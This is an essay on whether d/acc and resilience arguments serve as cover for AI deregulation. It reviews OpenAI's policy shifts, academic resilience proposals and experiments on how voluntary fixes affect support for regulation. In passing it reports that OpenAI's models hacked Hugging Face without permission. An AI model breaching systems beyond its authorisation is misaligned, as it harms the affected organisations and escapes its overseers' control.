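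If he is right, the campaign against regulation damages the defensive programme that is supposedly its cover, and a sincere supporter of d/acc has good reason to oppose Leading the Future. His argument applies only to advocates who deny the danger, though. Someone who prefers resilience can still tell legislators that the danger is serious and that fixing hospital computers is a better response than restricting AI companies.

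Leicht proposed that accelerationists redirect their spending as well as change their message. He wanted them to stop attacking moderates and to help pass a law in 2027 that included, at a minimum, policies to help workers and some outside oversight of AI companies.

### OpenAI's change of position

OpenAI took a more definite position in September. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asked Congress for mandatory safety rules based on what models can do. The rules would apply only to the few laboratories building the most capable models, which partly answers the worry that regulation would protect established companies from competition. He also wanted governments to set shared standards for when AI development should slow down or stop.

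Lehane built his argument on Brockman's idea of a "defenders window", a limited time in which people can use AI to strengthen important systems before powerful attacks become common. Lehane argued that policymakers have a similar window in which to pass safeguards. Leicht suspected that the same premise served as cover for inaction, but Lehane used it to argue for regulating quickly.

Lehane endorsed four California bills, some of which OpenAI had declined to endorse before. He attributed the change to the recent jump in AI's capabilities. The bills would have different effects on OpenAI:

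- SB 1119 would require age checks, parental controls and independent audits for companion chatbots that children use. It could be costly for the maker of ChatGPT.
- SB 813 would set up a process for approving organizations that assess AI risks.
- AB 1405 would regulate AI auditors.
- AB 1864 would make companies that synthesize DNA follow federal standards for screening.

Of the four bills, only the first plainly restricts OpenAI's own products. The DNA bill is a sensible defence against engineered diseases, but OpenAI gives up nothing by supporting it. The legislature had already passed all four, so the endorsement could influence only the governor's decision. OpenAI would have given up more by backing them six months earlier, against its industry's lobbyists.

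Lehane supported requiring companies to notify any organization whose security their models had breached without permission, if the models then reached protected systems or confidential information. This requirement would have affected OpenAI in July, when its models hacked Hugging Face.

Lehane also listed New York's RAISE Act among the laws OpenAI has supported. One can support a law and oppose the man who wrote it, but Brown and colleagues report that it was his legislation that had angered the donors to Leading the Future, the biggest of whom was OpenAI's president.

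At the end of November, Brockman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Parekh noticed that they named no role for government or means of enforcement. Amodei, by contrast, wanted an agency that could stop a training run. OpenAI has asked for binding rules in one essay and described limits without binding rules in another. The April blueprint fits Leicht's description of a fig leaf fairly well, and the September proposals less well. A vote on a specific federal bill that would restrict OpenAI would be a much better test than either set of proposals.

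### Resilience as work for government

OpenAI has an obvious interest in policies that don't restrict its models. The academics Arvind Narayanan of Princeton and Sayash Kapoor have made a fuller case for resilience. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools. They defended resilience in a later essay for the institute, replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI is abnormal enough to justify governments stopping companies from selling dangerous models.

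Kapoor and Narayanan call this an extraordinary intervention, meaning a measure with at least one of three features: it restricts people before anyone has shown harm, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance through an emergency order. They don't reject every such measure, but they want a stronger justification for each feature it has.

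Kapoor and Narayanan mainly argue against nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands by controlling who can have it. Inspectors can enforce limits on nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They see no similar physical bottleneck for AI. The core techniques are well known, and rivals can match the best models within months. To keep control, a government would have to restrict open models, then access to capable closed ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. A single discovery that made training much cheaper could still make these restrictions ineffective. If restrictions delay the spread of dangerous AI by only a few months, they conclude, governments should urgently use that time to strengthen society's defences.

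Computer security is the advocates' best example. When worms began spreading across the early internet, teenagers could bring down major websites. People responded with safer browsers, faster repairs and payments to anyone who reported a flaw. They also built programs that search for flaws automatically, which for years have worked on a scale no human could match. Attackers can use these programs for free too, but defenders have gained more from them, partly because they have better access to the systems they are testing.

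Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to extend this kind of protection to schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, which rarely have security experts. They also recommend better screening of DNA orders and closer tracking of dangerous materials to guard against biological attacks. These measures help whether or not the attacker used AI.

A critic could use against Kapoor and Narayanan their line that resilience "does not impose costs on AI companies", which is surely part of its appeal to those companies. DNA manufacturers would instead have to pay to screen their orders, and taxpayers would have to fund hospital security. But Kapoor and Narayanan's defence-first view asks the government to do considerably more. They say it must "legislate and allocate funding", coordinate its agencies and build early warning systems, and they blame the lack of progress on a federal government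 that finds ordinary policymaking very difficult. They also describe transparency rules, audits and legal protection for safety researchers as common ground with people who fear AI more than they do.

The claim about bottlenecks is the weakest part of their case. Building the most advanced AI takes huge numbers of chips from the narrow supply chain that Carlsmith described, and Buterin's soft pause depends on that supply chain. Kapoor and Narayanan consider export controls on chips a modest measure, but they point out that these controls don't keep dangerous abilities scarce for long when published models are only months behind the most advanced ones.

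Whether a delay of a few months is worthwhile depends on the defence. The group that repaired PHP needed about ten weeks, so a three-month delay would have covered the whole job. A hospital that needs three years to replace its old computers would be almost as exposed after the delay as before it. Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree, since they think testing models before release could give defenders useful time. Their argument concerns people who misuse AI, and it applies much less to an AI system that escapes human control, the danger that most worries many of Buterin's critics.

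### The case for institutional reform

In November 2026, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan joined Rishi Bommasani to start a research organization, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote that resilience is the most neglected defence against AI's risks and "must become central", alongside other defences such as alignment. They expected AI to keep improving quickly, but thought its effects would be limited by how fast people and organizations change, which would be slower.

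Kapoor and colleagues disagreed both with AI executives who expect superintelligence to sweep existing institutions aside and with people who treat every existing institution as fixed. They accepted that slowing change "can buy valuable time", but not that preserving the status quo should be a goal in itself. Their example was resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers.

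Kapoor and colleagues propose reforms that could mean fewer rules in some areas. For instance, they want to know how regulators could speed up clinical trials, which may become the bottleneck if AI discovers drugs much faster. Drug companies would welcome that as deregulation. But not everyone who wants to loosen one rule opposes rules in general. Someone can support faster drug approval and also funding for outbreak detection, which Buterin wanted in 2023.

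These academics and the safety critics disagree mainly about how much time governments have. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their tests, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. Governments may have years to repair hospitals and reform agencies if that gap persists, but the danger could arrive before legislators agree on a budget if AI systems soon conduct good research by themselves. Buterin found the possibility that defences will come too late the most compelling objection to d/acc, and it is just as strong an objection to resilience.

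### The label and the argument

Of these documents, Buterin's passage on SB 1047 comes closest to using d/acc against a specific bill, but he didn't claim that d/acc was a reason to oppose it. Clifford preferred strengthening defence to weakening offence, but he treated regulation as a separate question. OpenAI's list of 20 ideas, Lehane's essay, and Kapoor and Narayanan's reply to Thompson don't use the term d/acc.

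In these documents, the people who spent the most money to discourage AI laws argued about innovation, legal uncertainty and the role of Congress, without using Buterin's vocabulary. This weakens the claim that d/acc serves as cover for deregulation. But these are only a few documents, and lobbyists may have used the label in letters or testimony on other bills.

Arguments for defence and resilience can serve as cover for deregulation even when the people making them have never heard of d/acc, because a lobbyist can still recommend stronger defences in place of limits on AI companies. The best example is OpenAI in spring 2026, when its staff were promoting resilience while its president was paying for attacks on a safety law's author. The best counterexample is Kapoor and Narayanan, who openly oppose some restrictions on AI companies and name the laws and public spending they want instead.

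### The law in December 2026

By the start of December 2026, Congress had passed no law overriding state AI rules or setting general safety duties for AI developers. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act remained the main models for state safety laws. Colorado had replaced its earlier law with a weaker one. The executive order still directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws, and the Federal Trade Commission's statement was only a proposal.

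Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January. According to Parekh, Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected the patchwork of state laws to survive the election but thought a federal standard and tougher oversight had become possible.

Some of the largest AI companies have also moved closer to the states' position. Amodei wants federal law mainly to set minimum standards, and he doesn't think obeying it should protect a company from lawsuits. Lehane hopes states will agree on common safeguards that Congress can later adopt, an approach he calls "reverse federalism". President Trump would still have to sign any federal bill, and his administration has spent the past year trying to limit what the states can do.

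## Whether offering a technical fix weakens support for rules

D/acc could weaken the case for regulation even if no lobbyist ever mentioned it. Voters, lawmakers and the staff of AI companies might simply hear that capable people are building defences and feel less need for a law. This is the weak version of the charge. The effect would have to pass through four steps:

1. People hear about the defensive work.
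2. They worry less about AI, or put more trust in the people who make it.
3. They want fewer or weaker rules.
4. Lawmakers respond to what they want.

If any step between a technical fix and lower support for rules is weak, the overall effect will be small. If news of defensive work lowered support for a safety law by 15 percentage points among voters who heard it, but only 2 percent heard it, support across the electorate would fall by 0.3 points, too little for an ordinary poll to detect. Most voters have probably never heard of d/acc, so any effect on the law probably comes through small, influential audiences, such as legislative staff and the engineers whom AI companies want to hire.

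Nobody seems to have run an experiment on d/acc itself, so the evidence comes from other subjects, mostly the environment. Some of it applies to d/acc better than the rest.

### Companies that restrain themselves

In experiments reported in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) found that fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek much stricter regulation. In such programmes, companies limit the harm they do without being legally required to. The proposed rules covered six environmental issues and included a ban on all plastic packaging for food and drink (Dana and Nadler, 2019, *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*).

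The results for activists and officials are the most worrying for d/acc, because these are the small, influential audiences it might plausibly reach. The results are also surprising, since people who follow an issue closely might be expected not to be swayed by a modest gesture.

But the effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined, and d/acc is nothing like an industry-wide programme. The voluntary commitments that AI companies began making to the White House in 2023 come closer. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on how well they had kept those commitments. All 16 got credit for having a forum for sharing information, but only seven for a forum that shares information about risks, and only two for sharing information with the government. The list of signatories alone would therefore make the industry look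 far more united than the scores do.

AI companies also start with little public trust. Ipsos' *Are the latest AI safeguards enough?* found that most Americans backed the 2023 commitments, but many did not trust the companies to develop AI responsibly. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, a June 2026 survey of 1,690 adults, found that only 9.1 percent thought AI rules proposed by the industry were primarily designed to protect the public. This distrust should limit how much a company's own announcement weakens support for rules. It might not limit the effect of d/acc, since people have less reason to suspect an air filter from a charity than a safety plan from OpenAI.

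### A nudge and a carbon tax

Three behavioural scientists tested whether an easy policy reduces support for a hard one, a carbon tax of $40 a ton. The easy policy was a nudge, a measure that steers people without forcing them. Electricity companies would enrol households in a green energy plan unless they opted out.

Participants imagined they were policymakers. Some could choose either the tax or nothing. Others could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither, so nobody had to give up the tax to get the nudge. The table shows how many chose the tax, alone or with the nudge.

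| Participants | Nudge on offer | Support for the tax without the nudge | Support with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | Green energy | 70% | 55% |
| 401 | Green energy | 72% | 63% |
| 399, reminded of the tax's cost | Green energy | 46% | 38% |
| 402, reminded of the tax's cost | Green energy | 45% | 26% |
| 400, reminded of the tax's cost | Retirement savings | 44% | 44% |

The falls in the second and third rows are small enough to be due to chance, but the pattern is consistent. In the last row, a nudge about pensions had no effect on support for a carbon tax, so the falls weren't just due to people's reluctance to adopt two policies at once.

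The researchers also surveyed 641 graduates of a public policy school, over half of whom had worked in jobs that influenced policy. Support for the tax was 76 percent when the question about it came first and 59 percent when the question about the nudge came first. Across all the environmental experiments, the average effect was 0.30 standard deviations, which is modest but large enough to decide a close vote.

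The final experiment is the most useful for people who promote d/acc. Support for the tax was 60 percent when the nudge came first, but 72 percent when participants also learned how little the nudge would achieve. Support for the nudge hardly changed. So an advocate of defence can probably avoid weakening support for rules by telling people plainly how much the defences leave undone. Clifford included a warning of this kind, but his "free lunch" remark encourages the hope that a problem will go away without anybody having to pay much, which is the hope the researchers blamed for the effect.

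The effect may be smaller with AI. A carbon tax raises people's own heating bills, which gives them a motive to favor an alternative, whereas the direct costs of AI safety tests fall on a few companies, though an engineer who owns shares in one of them has much the same motive. Participants in the experiments also made hypothetical choices, only minutes after reading about the policies.

### What geoengineering research found

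Climate researchers have argued for years about whether plans to engineer the climate will make people less willing to cut emissions. Some of their experiments suggest that such plans do, while others suggest that they make people more willing.

Victoria Campbell-Arvai and colleagues (2017) gave an online sample of 984 American adults information about removing carbon dioxide from the air. Reading about carbon removal in general, or about machines that capture the gas directly, made climate change seem less threatening, and people who felt less threatened gave less support to policies for cutting emissions. This matches what critics of d/acc would predict for the second and third steps of the chain. Reading about planting forests did not have that effect.

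Christine Merk and colleagues (2016) found the reverse in an experiment in which more than 650 Germans could spend real money on offsetting carbon emissions. Those who first learned about spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight spent more on offsets than the others did, apparently because the idea alarmed them.

Kaitlin Raimi and colleagues (2019) found that Americans worried less about climate change and were less supportive of emission cuts after reading about geoengineering as a major solution. The effect was smaller when they read that it was only a small part of the solution.

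These results suggest that a comforting defence weakens demand for rules more than a frightening one does. Air filters and vaccines are comforting, while an AI system that can break into a bank's computers to protect them is closer to the frightening kind. If so, the most plainly defensive d/acc projects, which are the easiest to justify, may also be the most likely to make people complacent.

### Experiments on AI

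The closest experiment on AI measured support for a project, not a law. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey about AI systems that might have feelings, members of the American public rated their support for an AI project on a scale from −2 to 2. Average support was 0.04 when they heard nothing about safeguards, 0.25 when they heard that the project had them, and −0.70 when they heard that it had none.

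This supports the respectability claim, since mentioning safeguards made an AI project more acceptable. But mentioning them raised support by only 0.21 points, while news that there were none lowered it by 0.74. People may already assume that a project has some safeguards. If so, a company would gain little support by advertising them and lose much more if somebody showed that they were missing.

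In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read good news about AI's effect on the environment, bad news, or nothing. Participants then rated their support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies from −100 to 100. Average support was about 42 among those who read nothing. It was 4.2 points lower among those who read good news, but that difference could be due to chance, a caution the paper's abstract omits. Bad news raised support by 5.4 points.

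The same good news made people 20.5 points more optimistic about AI's environmental effect. If all the change in support came through optimism, each added point of optimism lowered support for regulation by about a fifth of a point. People who read the good news still favoured regulation, with average support of about 37. But the news was about energy-saving buildings, and a story about stopping a plague might change people's views more.

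In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries. People who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to want regulation, but trust in technology companies was not significantly associated with wanting it. These correlations can't show what would happen if someone became less worried. But they suggest that d/acc would weaken support for rules mainly by making AI seem less dangerous, and hardly at all by improving the companies' image.

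Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people with high incomes, more education and professional jobs were less inclined than others to prioritise safety over innovation, but more in favour of governments rather than technology companies making the rules. The most influential audience for the argument that defence can replace regulation might therefore be partly sympathetic to it.

Another poll found that support for a ban fell when people were offered a middle option. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, a group that does polling and research on advanced AI, surveyed 1,007 likely American voters about banning local data centres. 57 percent chose a ban over data centres with no special AI rules, but only 38 percent chose it over data centres with required safeguards. Respondents had to pick one of two options, so making one more attractive was bound to reduce support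 for the other. The carbon tax experiments are stronger evidence because participants could support both policies.

A set of binding rules drew people away from the ban. The same voters preferred required government review of powerful models to voluntary review by 65 percent to 22. This poll should worry campaigners for safety rules less than those who want to stop AI development, who could fairly see such rules as a rival to a ban.

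### Regulating oneself to forestall a law

If voluntary action lowers demand for a law, companies have a reason to act voluntarily whether or not they care about the problem. Stock exchanges, for example, have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices fall sharply, and Malhotra wrote for Stanford GSB (2019) that these may save the exchanges from a tax.

The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett set out the logic in a model published in 2000. Companies first choose how far to restrain themselves. Citizens then decide whether to campaign for a law, which costs them time and money. Let *V*(*L*) be what the law would be worth to citizens, *V*(*s*) what the companies' own restraint is worth, and *F* the cost of the campaign. Citizens campaign only if

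*V*(*L*) − *V*(*s*) > *F*.

Suppose the law is worth 100 to citizens and campaigning for it costs them 30. If companies offer restraint worth 70, citizens have no reason to campaign because they end up with 70 either way, and the companies avoid a stricter law. If campaigning cost 80, restraint worth 20 would be enough. The economists found supporting evidence in American data on toxic chemicals, where companies cut their emissions more when membership of conservation groups was higher.

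So forestalling a law isn't necessarily bad for the public. In the model, people get real protection without the expense of a political fight, but only because the threat of a law is credible. A company that spends money to frighten politicians away from AI rules is in effect raising *F*, which lets it offer less protection.

The good result also depends on citizens knowing what the restraint is worth. If a company offers protection worth 20 and people think it is worth 70, they won't campaign for rules, and they will be 50 worse off than they believe. This is the most serious problem in applying the model to d/acc, because people can measure toxic emissions but have no agreed measure of how much a defensive project protects them from AI. Half of the safety tests that Ren and colleagues examined mostly measured AI models' general ability.

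Self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delays, according to Egorov and Harstad's *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (2017), which models companies, activists and a regulator who all act over time. In the model, when a regulator is active, companies restrain themselves to head off public rules, and activists boycott them to make such rules more likely. A two-year delay would matter far more for AI than for plastic packaging if Buterin's critics are right about how soon superintelligence could arrive.

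Sarah Myers West, who helps run the AI Now Institute, a research centre critical of the industry, has made a similar accusation against OpenAI. She said in the institute's *What normal Americans not AI companies want for AI* that "there's always a qualifier" in the company's calls for regulation, such as a threshold that excludes everything it already sells. OpenAI's April blueprint, which proposes audits for some future generation of models, fits her description. But a company that sincerely thinks today's models are safe enough could make the same proposal.

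### Baptists and bootleggers

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described an odd alliance behind American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the laws closed their legal competitors for a day. The two groups didn't have to cooperate. A politician could vote for the law and give the Baptists' moral reasons, while the bootleggers made money.

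Marc Andreessen applied the "Baptists and bootleggers" comparison to AI in June 2023. He cast people who sincerely fear AI as the Baptists, and executives who would profit from rules that keep out new competitors as the bootleggers. Critics of d/acc can reverse the comparison, so that the Baptists are the people making vaccines and air filters, and the bootleggers are companies and investors who make more money if Congress passes nothing.

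D/acc could serve as cover even though Buterin is sincere, because the Baptists in Yandle's story were sincere too. But the bootleggers needed the Baptists, since no politician wanted to defend a law by saying it helped criminals. Opponents of AI rules have had little need of d/acc, because they have mostly relied on other respectable arguments.

Yandle's idea explains who will pay for a campaign, but not whether the law is good. A ban on Sunday alcohol sales may reduce drunkenness no matter who profits from it. Both sides of the AI debate can likewise call each other bootleggers without settling whether a rule is good. They would learn more by asking what a particular rule would cost each company, and whether it would make people safer even if all its supporters had selfish reasons for backing it.

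### How defensive work can increase demand for rules

In two studies, Dana and Nadler found that public support for making a contested practice compulsory could increase after companies announced they were voluntarily adopting it. The practices included selling cage-free eggs and using sustainable timber, and the effect varied with people's politics. One explanation they considered was that a company's action alerts people to a problem they hadn't thought needed a law.

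This result and that of Malhotra and colleagues could both be right, though they seem to conflict, because the two teams asked about different laws. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require what some companies already did, while Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws that would go much further. Together, the results plausibly imply that if one AI company waits 14 days before using a new model for research, people may become more willing to make every company wait 14 days and less willing to demand a year.

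Defensive work can also make people more aware of a danger. The researchers who found the flaws in PHP were trying to protect people, and their discovery led website operators around the world to take their sites offline. Learning about a problem tends to increase concern, though sometimes only slightly. In *The Effects of Exposure to Information About Animal Welfare Reforms* (2022), an experiment with 1,520 people, those who read about current farming practices opposed animal farming 0.17 standard deviations more than those who read about something unrelated.

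A discussion of AI risk at Harvard University had a larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI, if nothing impeded its development, rose from 50 to 70 percent. People who knew least about the subject beforehand changed their minds most. The audience had chosen to attend, and the survey had no comparison group. The event was about the danger, whereas a d/acc conference is mostly about solutions. But the result suggests how much a builder who had never thought about AI risk might change their views after a day among people who take it seriously.

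Buterin is the best-known example of a d/acc supporter who moved toward supporting rules, since safety critics' arguments led him to propose the soft pause. People like him might never have joined a movement that began by asking for a pause. But his case doesn't show what usually happens, and others may join d/acc, start a company and give no more thought to rules.

Defensive companies can also lobby for regulation. A firm that audits AI models earns more if the law requires audits, and a firm that screens DNA orders earns more if every manufacturer must screen them. Some companies even want strict rules on themselves because the rules would cost their rivals more. Dana and Nadler cite research on firms that adopt costly standards in the hope of triggering such a law. Yandle calls groups that support a regulation because they profit from it "bootleggers", and def/acc could create bootleggers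 who support safety rules.

A technical fix can also make a rule cheaper to obey. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, endorsed international limits in 1986, while it was working on substitutes to sell. The carbon tax experiments found a smaller effect of the same kind, with support for the tax rising from 60 to 73 percent when participants learned that the revenue could reduce other taxes. If d/acc produced cheap tools for testing models or securing data centres, companies would lose one of their arguments against a law that made such tools mandatory.

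### An experiment on d/acc

A direct test would have to separate the effect of the defences from the effect of the name. Researchers could give everyone the same short account of the dangers of AI, and then randomly assign people to five groups:

- One group reads nothing more.
- One reads about an unrelated invention, such as a better battery.
- One reads about vaccines, air filters and secure software, with no label.
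- One reads about the same projects under the name "defensive accelerationism".
- One reads the labelled version, plus Buterin's statement that defences are not enough and his proposals for liability and a soft pause.

All participants would then say how worried they were, how far they trusted AI companies, and whether they supported required safety tests, liability, and a federal law that blocks state rules. The survey should let them support both defence and regulation, as in the carbon tax experiments. Giving them a chance to sign a real letter to Congress would show whether they act on their answers, and a second survey a month later would show whether the effect lasted.

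If support for safety tests fell in the third group, defence itself would be making people complacent. If it fell further in the fourth, the label would also be reducing support. If support recovered in the fifth, people who promote d/acc could fix the problem by describing all of Buterin's programme, not only the appealing half.

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in support from 65 to 60 percent, at the usual standard of significance, the researchers would need about 1,500 people in each group, or 7,500 in all. Detecting a 15-point drop would take only about 170 per group, so it would be feasible to look for a large effect among legislative staff or AI engineers, who are harder to recruit than the general public but much more likely to have heard of d/acc.
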